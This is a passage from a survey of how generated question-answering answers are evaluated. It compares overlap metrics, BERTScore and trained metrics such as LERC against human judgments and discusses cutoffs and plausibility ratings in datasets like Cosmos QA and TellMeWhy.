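| BLEU-1 | 0.617 | 0.443 | |
| BLEU-4 | 0.563 | 0.437 | |
| ROUGE-L | 0.707 | 0.570 | |
| METEOR | 0.752 | 0.642 | |
| F1 | | | 0.591 |
| Sentence mover's similarity | 0.474 | 0.488 | 0.376 |
| BERTScore | 0.733 | 0.406 | 0.448 |
| BERTScore with passage and question | 0.741 | 0.415 | 0.434 |

(Sentence mover's similarity represents each sentence as one vector and measures how far the candidate's vectors must move to become the reference's.)

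METEOR came first on both free-form datasets, and Chen and colleagues recommended it for generated answers. Its lead over BERTScore on NarrativeQA is so small that it could easily be chance, but its lead on SemEval, 0.642 to 0.406, is too large for that. All four overlap metrics did worse on SemEval than on NarrativeQA. Chen and colleagues had expected this, because SemEval answers are freer in form and often share no words with the passage. For example, the reference answer to why someone threw away the old batteries is "They were no longer useful".

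BERTScore's fall is the more surprising, since it was designed to recognise the same meaning in different wording. Chen and colleagues do not explain the fall. One likely reason is that wrong answers about everyday routines usually stay on the subject, and BERTScore gives partial credit for related words even when the answer is wrong.

The ranking of the metrics depends a little on the correlation coefficient. On NarrativeQA, BERTScore correlates better with human judgments than ROUGE-L under Spearman's ρ (0.733 to 0.707) but slightly worse under Kendall's τ (0.573 to 0.577).

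The last row shows the effect of adding the passage and question to BERTScore, which ordinarily compares only the two answers. Chen and colleagues fed BERT the passage, question and answer together so that the vectors for the answer's words could reflect what the passage says about them. The correlation rose by about 0.01 on the two free-form datasets, which was not statistically significant, and fell by about the same amount on ROPES. They point out that BERT's training did not include passages, questions and answers joined in this way.

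Questions like the one about "tip A" and "tip B" make ROPES difficult for F1, but its 0.591 also reflects the removal of exact matches. This removed most of the correct answers, since a correct span is usually an exact match, and left the difficult part of the dataset. The raters gave about 400 of the 500 remaining answers a 1. F1 gives exact matches a perfect score by definition, so it would match human judgments considerably better over all the answers.

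### MOCHA and a metric trained on human scores

A year later, Chen and colleagues built *MOCHA*, a much larger collection with human scores for about 40,000 candidate answers from six datasets. NarrativeQA, Cosmos QA, Social IQa and MCScript (the dataset behind the SemEval task) supplied free-form questions. Where the original questions were multiple choice, the correct option became the reference. DROP, which tests numerical reasoning, and Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell who or what a phrase refers to, supplied mostly span answers. Crowdworkers saw the passage, the question, the reference and the candidate, and scored the candidate from 1 to 5 against the reference.

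This is Pearson's r with the human scores on the test set:

| Dataset | Average reference length | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | BERT trained on sentence similarity | LERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | 7.5 | 0.670 | 0.701 | 0.711 | 0.779 | 0.789 | 0.824 |
| NarrativeQA | 5.8 | 0.472 | 0.495 | 0.615 | 0.534 | 0.686 | 0.738 |
| MCScript | 4.3 | 0.260 | 0.297 | 0.502 | 0.194 | 0.449 | 0.694 |
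| Social IQa | 3.9 | 0.549 | 0.558 | 0.637 | 0.584 | 0.666 | 0.799 |
| DROP | 3.6 | 0.387 | 0.366 | 0.568 | 0.328 | 0.715 | 0.712 |
| Quoref | 2.3 | 0.578 | 0.604 | 0.716 | 0.286 | 0.750 | 0.741 |
| Average | | 0.486 | 0.503 | 0.624 | 0.450 | 0.676 | 0.751 |

METEOR is again the best of the standard metrics on average. BERTScore is the least predictable. It beats METEOR on Cosmos QA, which has the longest references, and comes last on MCScript, DROP and Quoref. It seems to do especially badly on short answers, perhaps because a related but wrong word can contribute a large part of the score.

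On these figures, Cosmos QA looks like the easiest of the six datasets to score automatically, which is odd because its answers are so open-ended. The source of the candidate answers probably explains this. Chen and colleagues made some by *back-translation*, translating the reference into another language and back to get a paraphrase. GPT-2 generated the others, and few of its answers to the commonsense questions were good. Most candidates that got a 5 on Cosmos QA and Social IQa were back-translated references, so a metric could do well just by distinguishing reworded references from GPT-2's bad answers.

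Chen and colleagues also report results separately for each source, but only for LERC, their own trained metric. On the Cosmos QA validation set, LERC's correlation was 0.852 over all candidates, but 0.714 over the back-translated ones and 0.636 over those from GPT-2. On Social IQa, it fell from 0.777 over all candidates to about 0.60 for either source. On NarrativeQA, where the models wrote better answers, LERC did better on the models' answers than on all candidates together. Mixing the sources probably inflates the other metrics' Cosmos QA figures too. Huang and colleagues used the metrics to judge GPT-2's answers to Cosmos QA questions, and for that purpose 0.7 or 0.8 is likely to be too optimistic.

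LERC is a version of BERT that takes the passage, question, reference and candidate as input and predicts the human score. Chen and colleagues first trained it on four multiple-choice datasets to predict which of two answers to a question was correct, or whether both were. They then trained it to predict the *MOCHA* scores. For the results in the table, they left out the dataset under test and trained on the other five, which matches the case of grading a new dataset without collecting human scores for it.

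Most of LERC's large lead over the standard metrics comes from training on comparisons of sentences or answers, and little comes from the passage. BERT trained on general sentence similarity, which isn't given the passage or the question, already averages 0.676. A version of LERC that skipped the first training stage and was given only the two answers averaged 0.742 on the validation set. Adding the passage and question lowered this to 0.726, and adding the first training stage then raised it to 0.755. Bulian and colleagues found much the same when they gave BEM the passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that few of the candidates required the passage, so LERC may have learned to ignore it.

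In 35% of the 40 validation answers on which LERC's score was furthest from the human score, LERC had missed a paraphrase, such as "She was an escort" for "Prostitution". In 22.5% it had failed to use the passage. In another 15% it had given a high score to an answer with the opposite meaning, including 4.32 out of 5 for "kind" when the reference was "mean".

LERC, a trained metric, fixes much of BLEU's tendency to score paraphrases too low. In a comparison of 40 cases, BLEU-1 made this error in 37. LERC was wrong in the other three, usually on answers that resembled the reference. For a question about the age at which a man had a bounty on his head, LERC gave "19" a perfect 5, although the reference answer was "18". BLEU-1 correctly gave it zero.

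### Pairs that word overlap cannot separate

Chen and colleagues were worried that a metric could look good on weak models' answers and fail on better ones. They therefore wrote 200 *minimal pairs*, 50 for each of the four free-form datasets. Each pair consists of two new candidates that share about as many words with the reference, one of them better than the other. For the reference "As someone who appreciates what Kendall does", the better candidate is "Taylor appreciates Kendall" and the worse one is "Kendall appreciates Taylor". The table shows how often each metric preferred the better candidate, with half a point for a tie:

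| Metric | Cosmos QA | NarrativeQA | MCScript | Social IQa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 52% | 53% | 54% | 55% | 53.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 53% | 53% | 57% | 53% | 54.0% |
| METEOR | 57% | 60% | 62% | 53% | 58.0% |
| BERTScore | 74% | 70% | 58% | 62% | 66.0% |
| BERT trained on sentence similarity | 59.3% | 70.6% | 70% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| LERC | 72.6% | 80% | 87.3% | 81.3% | 80.3% |

(The averages for ROUGE-L and METEOR follow from their rows. Chen and colleagues print 61.2 and 54.)

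Guessing which of two candidate answers is better would be right 50% of the time, and with 200 pairs, the results for BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L are indistinguishable from guessing. METEOR does slightly better. On Cosmos QA, the metric with a correlation of 0.711 with human judgments picks the better candidate only 57% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the correlation mostly reflects easy contrasts between good answers and very bad ones, while the two answers in each pair are close in quality.

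The pairs are designed to be hard for overlap metrics, so the 54% figure is weak evidence of how often ROUGE-L errs in ordinary use. The pairs matter more as models improve, because GPT-2's bad answers were often easy to spot, while a stronger model's wrong answer is more likely to be fluent and on topic, and to differ from the right one in a detail.

BERTScore does better here than in the correlation table. It beats METEOR on average and does about as well as LERC on Cosmos QA, although 50 pairs are too few to rank those two. BERTScore's vectors evidently contain some of the information needed to tell who appreciates whom. Its weakness in the correlation table comes from comparing scores across different questions, where answers vary in type and length as well as correctness.

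### Answers from competition systems

*MOCHA* relies on fairly weak models and on artificial paraphrases. Scialom and Hill (2021), in *BEAMetrics*, used answers from real competitors. They compiled human ratings from 11 datasets for several language tasks, including 9,000 answers by the top five systems in a 2020 question-answering competition. Raters had marked each answer definitely correct, plausibly correct or definitely incorrect. Scialom and Hill computed Pearson's r in two ways, once with both kinds of correct answer counted as correct and once with only the definite ones:

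| Measure | Definitely or plausibly correct | Definitely correct only |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.416 |
| METEOR | 0.337 | 0.401 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.124 | 0.109 |
| BLEU | 0.108 | 0.120 |
| Length of the answer | 0.149 | 0.110 |

These correlations are far lower than most of those in *MOCHA*, and BLEU and BERTScore do no better than measuring the answer's length. ROUGE-L and METEOR agree better with the stricter standard, which makes sense because an answer that is only plausibly correct is less likely to be on the reference list.

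Scialom and Hill argue that metrics get worse as the set of good answers becomes more varied and as judging them takes more general knowledge. Their results for text simplification, image captions and question answering fit this pattern. ROUGE-L's correlation with human judgments falls from 0.59 on one simplification dataset to 0.52 and 0.49 on captions, 0.35 on the competition answers and 0.20 on picture questions that need outside knowledge. Translation is an exception, since it should be among the easiest tasks but ROUGE-L reached only 0.17, perhaps because the translation data consist of relative rankings. Correlations from datasets with different rating methods are hard to compare.

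### Cutoffs

The comparisons so far have used the metrics' raw scores, but researchers often need a yes or no for each answer, which they get by choosing a cutoff. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this practice in research on detecting *hallucinations*, the false statements that language models produce. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and they commonly treat an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.3.

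Three annotators independently judged 200 answers that Mistral 7B, a small open model, had given to NQ-Open questions. The study then compared their consensus with the ROUGE-L labels and with the verdicts of a *model judge*, a language model that compares each answer with the reference:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L with cutoff 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
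| Model judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

Here precision and recall apply to whole answers. Precision is the share of the answers flagged by a grader that people also flag, and recall is the share of the answers flagged by people that the grader also flags. The study's abstract reports high recall and extremely low precision for ROUGE, which matches the table, but its discussion of the table says that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations.

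One can also recover the underlying counts. With 200 answers, the figures fit only if people flagged 70 of them, ROUGE-L flagged 167 and the model judge flagged 91. "Agreement" then turns out to be Cohen's kappa. "Flagged" must mean hallucinated, because ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8% of this model's NQ-Open answers when it answered without examples, and 20.9% when it had examples to follow. A metric that strict would hardly have accepted 167 out of 200. The counts are:

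| | People: wrong | People: correct |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L rejects | 67 | 100 |
| ROUGE-L accepts | 3 | 30 |
| Model judge rejects | 67 | 24 |
| Model judge accepts | 3 | 106 |

ROUGE-L rejected nearly every answer, including nearly all the wrong ones and 100 of the 130 correct ones. According to the study's error analysis, it most often rejected correct answers because they were long.

These rates are not typical because the study, which aimed to examine ROUGE's failures, selected answers on which ROUGE-L and the model judge disagreed. The counts imply that the two disagreed on at most 130 of the 200 answers, so the sample also included some on which they agreed. Including many disputed answers makes at least one of the two graders look worse than it would on ordinary answers.

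ROUGE did better on the full datasets. There the study took the model judge's verdicts as the standard and measured how often ROUGE scored an accepted answer above a rejected one. Averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, it did so 83% and 88% of the time for the two models tested, compared with 73% and 77% for BERTScore and 68% and 62% for BLEU. When the models first saw examples of short answers, ROUGE's figures rose to 88% and 92%. ROUGE thus ranks answers fairly well, at least by the model judge's standard, and much of its error comes from applying one cutoff to answers of very different lengths. When Llama 3.1 8B had examples to follow on TriviaQA, ROUGE-L accepted 63.7% of its answers and the model judge accepted 69.4%. For Mistral on NQ-Open without examples, the figures were 7.8% and 39.0%.

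The choice of labels greatly affected the detectors' scores. One detector uses *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it. For Mistral on NQ-Open, its AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the model judge's labels. The study reports this as a fall of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score, but the fall is 31% of the original score. Since guessing gives 0.5, the detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over chance. This was the largest fall for any of the published detectors. Some scores rose, including perplexity's for Llama on TriviaQA, which went from 0.733 to 0.789.

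Answer length explains much of this, as it did in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. On the Mistral answers to NQ-Open, length alone had an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE-L labels, higher than any real detector, but 0.634 with the model judge's labels.

No single cutoff solves the problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* reports published ROUGE-L cutoffs ranging from 0.1 to 1.0. With a badly chosen cutoff, a metric gives almost every answer the same label, and its kappa with human judgments can drop to zero. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that the BLEU and ROUGE families differ substantially in which answers they mark correct, and that choosing the metric to favour a particular method can raise that method's ranking.

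### Short list items

An overlap metric with a cutoff can also work well. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, built a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a certain award. To check their grading, they had people mark 3,313 list items from three recent language models as correct or incorrect. They compared these labels with a model judge and with ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single shared words, using a cutoff of 0.5:

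| Grader | Same verdict as people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 with cutoff 0.5 | 89.3% | 0.735 |
| Model judge | 92.8% | 0.793 |

The model judge still agrees better with human judgments, but its lead in kappa is 0.06, compared with 0.58 in *The Illusion of Progress*. ROUGE-1's kappa here is even slightly higher than the model judge's in that paper.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran explain that their list items are short names, dates, numbers and titles, which people seldom paraphrase. There is usually only one way to write "The Lazy Song", and a wrong title will share few words with it. The models had to write numbered lists, and a program extracted each item, so an introductory sentence could not lower the precision of a correct item. The program also matched each item to its most similar reference item before scoring, so an answer lost nothing for listing items in a different order.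 A manual check found 99.7% of these matches correct.

ROUGE-1's remaining errors were probably items that it accepted and people rejected. Together, the agreement rates and kappas in the table imply that people accepted about a quarter of the items and ROUGE-1 about three in ten, so ROUGE-1 was too lenient overall. Half of the questions in the check asked for details about each item, such as who received an award nomination and whether they won. An item with the right award and recipient but "won" instead of "nominated" would share most of its words with the reference and pass the cutoff.

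The same method would probably do much worse on Cosmos QA, where most answers are clauses with no standard wording.

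## Asking people whether an answer is plausible

Researchers can show people a generated answer along with the passage and ask whether the answer is plausible, instead of comparing it with a reference. Huang and colleagues did this for Cosmos QA and reported the result alongside the scores from the five automatic metrics.

### The Cosmos QA experiment

Huang and colleagues tested a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, first as OpenAI released it and then after further training, or *fine-tuning*, on the passages, questions and correct answers in the Cosmos QA training set. The model generated ten answers to each question by top-k sampling, which draws each word at random from the k words with the highest probability under the model. Huang and colleagues used values of k from 3 to 1,000 but do not report which value produced the scored answers. They left out questions whose correct choice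 is "None of the above".

A program computed the automatic scores by comparing each generated answer with its single reference, then averaging the results over the ten sets. The test set has about 6,400 usable questions, so there were about 64,000 answers per system.

For the human score, the researchers drew 200 questions at random. Workers on Mechanical Turk read the passage, the question and four generated answers. They selected every answer they found plausible, or "None of the above". Three workers judged each set of four, for 10 cents each, and an answer counted as correct only if all three selected it.

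| Measure | GPT-2 as released | GPT-2 after fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 10.7 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| METEOR | 7.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 13.9 | 22.1 | 1.6 |
| CIDEr | 0.05 | 0.17 | 3.4 |
| BERTScore F1 | 41.9 | 44.5 | 1.1 |
| Accepted by all three workers | 11.0% | 29.0% | 2.6 |

Huang and colleagues estimate that the workers who wrote the questions earned about $14.80 an hour. To earn as much from judging answers, a worker would have had to finish each set in 24 seconds, including the time to read a passage of about 70 words.

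One passage is about Bertrand Berry, an American football player who will miss Sunday's game with a partially torn groin. The question is what might happen if the injury does not heal in time. In a human answer, Berry is "benched for the rest of the season". The fine-tuned model wrote "He may miss the next few games", and the original model's answer was that Berry would be out for the rest of the week. Huang and colleagues mark both generated answers as correct. The original model did much worse on the headache question. Its answer began "She was so happy that I woke her up early", which is unrelated to the question.

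### The size of the improvement

All five metrics rank the fine-tuned model higher, as the workers did, but they differ greatly on how much it improved. METEOR rose by about a fifth and CIDEr more than tripled. (The ratio for BERTScore means little, because useless answers score well above zero.)

Agreement about which of two systems is better is weak evidence for a metric, since a coin toss would get it right half the time. A newer dataset provides a harder test. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, collected 15,000 questions that ask why something is true of a real person, place or event, many with several reference answers. They took the best metric score over the references, and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, decide whether each answer was logically equivalent to any of them. These are the results for questions about less well-known subjects:

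| Model | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore F1 | Correct, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.258 | 0.309 | 0.289 | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.223 | 0.327 | 0.242 | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.375 | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.188 | 0.274 | 0.207 | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.257 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 39.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash comes first on all three metrics, although GPT-4o accepted far fewer of its answers than of o3's. ROUGE-L and GPT-4o rank only six of the ten pairs of models in the same order. Answer length may be part of the reason. GPT-5.1 had a BERTScore recall of 0.42 but a precision of 0.07, which is typical of answers that contain the reference's content and much else. The Cosmos QA comparison avoids some of this problem because both systems are versions of one small model.

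Fine-tuning could also have raised the metrics without making more answers correct. The share of correct answers rose by a factor of 2.6, while CIDEr rose by a factor of 3.4. If fine-tuning had changed only the share of correct answers, the average score would have risen by a factor of 2.6 if wrong answers scored zero, and by less if they scored above zero. Sampling error could explain some of the difference, but it is more likely that the model learned the style of Cosmos QA answers. It had trained on about 24,000 examples, mostly short clauses, and an answer in that style shares more words with a reference whether or not it is correct.

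The low averages alone do not show that the metrics undercounted correct answers, because they also include wrong answers, and workers rejected 71% of the fine-tuned model's answers. A ROUGE-L average of 22.1 could mean that wrong answers averaged 20 and correct ones 27, which would be severe undercounting, or that wrong answers averaged 10 and correct ones 52, which would be much milder. Huang and colleagues do not report the scores for individual answers, which would show which case is closer to the truth. The human figures also come from 200 questions and the automatic ones from the whole test set, so the two samples may differ in difficulty.

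It is also unclear how many answers the workers judged. The paper describes four answers per question drawn "from the outputs of GPT2 without fine-tuning and GPT2-FT" (the fine-tuned model). This could mean four from each system, for 800 answers per system, or four in total, for about 400 per system. The percentages fit both readings, since 11% and 29% are whole numbers of answers either way. The second reading would also mean that workers saw answers from the good and bad systems side by side, which could have made them harsher on the bad one.

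If they judged 400 independent answers from each system, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points for the 11%, 4 points for the 29%, and 5 points for the gain of 18 points. But answers to the same question are not independent, because some questions are easy to answer plausibly. In the extreme case, where a system's answers to a question are all plausible or all implausible, there are only 200 independent observations per system, and the margin on the gain grows to about 8 points. Fine-tuning clearly helped by these workers' standard, but the acceptance rate could have risen by anywhere from 10 to 26 points.

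### Accepted answers that agree with the reference

Huang and colleagues expected questions like theirs to have several correct answers, but they found that more than 84% of the generated answers workers accepted were "semantically consistent" with the dataset's own correct answers. They conclude that Cosmos QA can serve as a benchmark for generated answers as well as for multiple choice.

This supports matching answers to a reference, as long as a program or a person can recognise the same idea in other words. A grader who always recognised this consistency would find at least 84% of the accepted answers. If the share is the same for both systems, acceptance rates of 11% and 29% would become about 9% and 24%, and the systems would stay in the same order. Most of the correct answers that overlap metrics score too low would then express the reference's idea in different words, and a better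 metric could recognise them.

The 84% covers only answers that workers had accepted, but a grader must also reject bad answers. Nobody reports how many rejected answers were consistent with the reference. There may be quite a few, because the rejected answers include those that only two of the three workers selected. If one rejected answer in ten was consistent, a grader who relied on consistency would accept about 31% of the fine-tuned model's answers. That is close to the workers' 29%, but many of them would be answers the workers had rejected.

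All three workers judged the remaining accepted answers (up to 16%) plausible, although these answers differed in content from the reference. Like the answer about the postal service, they would fail even with perfect matching against the reference.

For such open questions, 16% is surprisingly low. Kamalloo and colleagues graded answers to factual questions and found that better matching would still have missed up to a third of the correct answers that exact match had rejected. One likely reason for the low figure here is that all three workers had to agree, which favours the most obvious answers, and the person who wrote the reference probably thought of those too. Another is that fine-tuning had taught GPT-2 to imitate people answering similar questions.

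The test was probably also lenient. Huang and colleagues do not define semantic consistency or say who judged it, and two answers can be consistent without being equivalent. For example, "He may miss the next few games" is consistent with Berry being benched for the season, in that both have him not playing. The two are not equivalent under Bulian and colleagues' definition, because the first omits that Berry's season is over. A strict grader would therefore find fewer than 84% of the accepted answers.

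### Human answers put through the same test

Cosmos QA also has no human score to compare with the 29%, because the workers weren't asked to judge human-written answers in the same way. People scored 94% on the multiple-choice version, but that figure comes from a majority vote on which option was most plausible.

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), a group that included three of the four creators of Cosmos QA, made the missing comparison in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*. They studied *abduction*, which means inferring the most plausible explanation for incomplete observations. They gave people and models the first and last sentences of short stories and asked them to write what happened in between. Crowdworkers then saw both sentences with one of these hypotheses and labelled whether it explained them.

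All the judged systems were versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task. Two of them also received inferences, either as text or as vectors, from COMeT, a model that generates commonsense knowledge about events.

| Source of the hypothesis | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE | CIDEr | BERTScore | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 2.23 | 16.71 | 22.83 | 33.54 | 48.74 | 42.3% |
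| GPT-2 with COMeT text | 2.29 | 16.73 | 22.51 | 31.99 | 48.46 | 38.3% |
| GPT-2 with COMeT vectors | 3.03 | 17.66 | 22.93 | 32.00 | 48.52 | 44.6% |
| People | 8.25 | 26.71 | 30.40 | 53.56 | 53.30 | 96.0% |

The last row is much better evidence of undercounting than anything in the Cosmos QA results. Human hypotheses score only 8.25 on BLEU-4 and 30.4 on ROUGE, and wrong answers can't explain these scores, because people accepted 96% of the hypotheses. Even if the rejected 4% all scored zero, the accepted ones would average only 31.7 on ROUGE. Nearly all the lost points therefore come from hypotheses that people found satisfactory, whereas some of the points lost when human answers to NarrativeQA questions were scored against each other could have come from real disagreement about the story.

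The metrics score human hypotheses above those of every system, but most of them understate the gap. People accepted the best system's hypotheses less than half as often as human ones, yet that system reached 75% of the human score on ROUGE and 91% on BERTScore. BLEU-4 overstates the gap, with the system at 37% of the human score.

The metrics are little help in ranking the three systems. CIDEr and BERTScore both rank the plain fine-tuned model first, while people slightly preferred the model with COMeT vectors. Bhagavatula and colleagues do not say how many hypotheses people judged, so a difference of two points may be due to chance.

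The table also strengthens the suspicion that the unnamed BLEU variant in the Cosmos QA paper is not unsmoothed BLEU-4. In this study, systems with a ROUGE score of about 23 have a BLEU-4 of 2 or 3, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-2 in Cosmos QA has a ROUGE-L of 22.1 and a BLEU of 21.0.

### The best answer and an acceptable answer

Bhagavatula and colleagues also built a multiple-choice version, in which the reader picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. One story begins with Carl searching a store for flour tortillas and ends with him leaving very frustrated. The correct hypothesis is that the store had only corn tortillas, and the incorrect one is that the cashier was rude. A reader who compares the two will choose the corn tortillas, but a reader shown only the rude cashier and asked whether it explains Carl's frustration could reasonably say yes.

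Such cases are common in this dataset. For 1,000 test items, the researchers showed workers the incorrect hypothesis and asked where the story broke down. In 32.5% of cases it did not follow from the first observation, and in 45.3% it did not lead to the second. In the other 22.2% the story held together, and the hypothesis was wrong only because the alternative was more plausible. (The figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary wrong answers, because the researchers had used BERT to select pairs that were hard to tell apart.)

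In Cosmos QA, the multiple-choice task is to choose the most plausible answer, but in the generation experiment workers had to select every plausible answer. The same model can look better or worse depending on which question is used, so multiple-choice accuracy and the acceptance rate for generated answers are not directly comparable.

Choosing between hypotheses remains a common design. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) recorded the accuracy and reaction times of 120 people as they chose between two explanations for a pair of observations. Salimi's *AbductionBench* (2026) combines selection and generation tasks in one framework but keeps their formats distinct.

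### Ratings of validity in TellMeWhy

TellMeWhy, a 2021 dataset, contains about 30,000 questions about why characters in short stories do what they do, each with three human answers. For about a third of the questions, the answer is not in the story and the reader has to supply it from common sense. Because automatic evaluation worked poorly, the dataset came with a standard procedure for human judges.

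Lal, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *Using Commonsense Knowledge to Answer Why-Questions*, used that procedure to test larger models, some of which received commonsense knowledge from COMeT's successor. Three annotators read the story, the question and one answer, and rated their agreement that the answer was valid, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers reported the average rating and the share of valid answers, counting only ratings of 1 and 2 as valid.

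| Source of the answers | Average rating | Valid | Valid, when the answer is not in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 220 million parameters | 0.58 | 61% | 42% |
| T5-11B, 11 billion parameters | 1.21 | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion parameters | 1.17 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-3 with added knowledge | 1.32 | 87% | 85% |
| People | 1.35 | 99% | 97% |

GPT-3 with added knowledge had almost the same average rating as people (1.32 compared with 1.35), but its share of valid answers was 12 percentage points lower. Its ratings were more spread out, so its excellent answers made up for its bad ones in the average. Annotators strongly agreed with 52% of its answers and 44% of the human ones, but they gave a neutral or negative rating to about 11% of its answers and 1% of the human ones.

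Lal and colleagues give one example in which GPT-3's answer scored higher than a person's and one in which it scored lower. Asked why Matt and Sarah were pregnant, a person wrote that they "had previously been intimate together", which scored 1, while GPT-3 wrote that they wanted to have a baby, which scored 2. In another story, Maggie leaves a cup of green juice out for a while. The human answer, that something else needed her attention, scored 1, and GPT-3's answer, that the cup was too heavy, scored −2.

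The scale records both GPT-3's failures and the cases where annotators liked its answers better, whereas a yes-or-no question about each answer would have captured only the failures. Readers can see both only if researchers publish more than the average rating. They also need the human row, because without it they might think 1.32 out of 2 is a mediocre score.

People have to judge each new model's answers from scratch. To save money, Lal and colleagues stored about 7,000 judged answers so that the ratings could be reused when a later system gave the same answer to the same question. This helps when several similar models produce identical sentences. But an answer in new words is still hard to match to a stored one, so three new annotators have to judge it.

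### Judging with and without a reference

These three studies did not give workers a reference to compare the answer with. *MOCHA*, which reused questions from Cosmos QA, did:

| Task | Question for the worker | Reference shown | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | Which of these answers are plausible? | no | selected or not |
| Abductive explanations | Does this explain the two observations? | no | yes or no |
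| TellMeWhy | Is this answer valid, given the story and question? | no | −2 to 2 |
| *MOCHA* | How closely does this match the information in the reference? | yes | 1 to 5 |

Showing workers a reference answer narrows their task. If they see the human answer about Berry's season, they only have to decide how close "He may miss the next few games" is to it. Without a reference, they have to know roughly how a torn groin affects a football player, and they can also accept answers that the reference's author never considered, such as that the team will sign a replacement.

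Judging answers without a reference favors vague ones. A statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so "He may miss some games" is always at least as plausible as "He will miss the rest of the season". A model could therefore raise its acceptance rate just by giving vaguer answers. A reference counteracts this, because a vague answer leaves out what the reference contains. It can also help to ask whether a hypothesis *explains* the observations, which is a stricter test than asking whether it could be true. "Something went wrong at the store" is very likely true in Carl's case but explains almost nothing.

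Another remedy is to ask several narrower questions. *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (2023) tested explanations of unusual outcomes in everyday stories. Its additional human evaluation asked seven questions about whether each explanation was relevant, consistent and plausible. On one set of stories, GPT-3's explanations scored 100 for relevance to the context, 76 for consistency with it and 74 for plausibility. GPT-4's scored 98, 94 and 90. A single overall rating would have shown that GPT-4 was better, but not that GPT-3's explanations were relevant and mainly needed to stop contradicting the story.

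Other material on the screen can affect how plausible people find an answer, even if it adds no facts. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers to 100 commonsense questions on the five-point plausibility scale from their 2024 study. They showed each answer with an argument for it, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the official answer was the bedroom. The argument against this answer was that people often share bedrooms, which any rater already knew.

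The table gives the average human rating and, in brackets, the change from ratings collected earlier with no argument:

| Answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, official answer | 3.84 (−0.26) | 2.72 (−1.39) | 3.36 (−0.75) |
| Social IQa, incorrect option | 2.81 (+0.47) | 1.85 (−0.49) | 2.39 (+0.05) |
| CommonsenseQA, official answer | 3.91 (−0.44) | 3.28 (−1.08) | 3.70 (−0.65) |
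| CommonsenseQA, incorrect option | 2.86 (+0.45) | 1.96 (−0.45) | 2.24 (−0.17) |

A single argument against the official answer lowered its rating by more than one point. For Social IQa, the rating fell from "likely" to slightly below "plausible". Arguments *for* the official answer also lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious.

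The ratings without arguments came from the 2024 study, so different raters may account for part of the changes. That would not explain the differences between the columns, which are nearly as large. The experiment did not test reference answers, but its results make it likely that seeing one would affect how a worker judges another answer's plausibility. The other three answers on a Cosmos QA worker's screen may also have affected the worker's judgments.

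*GEAR* (2025) scores sets of hypotheses automatically for consistency, generalizability and diversity, without reference answers or human judges. Rewarding diversity suits a task with many good explanations, but a fixed scoring rule can't easily replace a reader's sense of what a tired blogger would probably have done.

### Answers near the boundary

Recent models give answers that all annotators accept far more often than GPT-2 did. For *Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce*, Hagiri, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list situations in which people might use household products. Three annotators checked each of 2,925 scenarios. All three accepted 82.9% of them, and two or more rejected only 3.0%.

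The task was easier than Cosmos QA, and the researchers also reversed the question. Their annotators marked the scenarios they thought *unlikely*, so anything they skipped counted as plausible. In Cosmos QA, workers marked the plausible answers, so anything they skipped counted as wrong. A tired or careless annotator who skips items therefore raises the score in the first study but lowers it in Cosmos QA. The scores of 82.9% and 29% differ partly for this reason and partly because the later model is much better.

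Some of the rejected scenarios were sensible but didn't fit the product. For a kitchen paper *holder*, GPT-4o-mini suggested wiping up spills, which is a use for the paper. Others were about choosing or looking after a product instead of using it. Annotators had to judge both whether a scenario was realistic and whether it fitted the product. They might have accepted these scenarios if asked only about realism.

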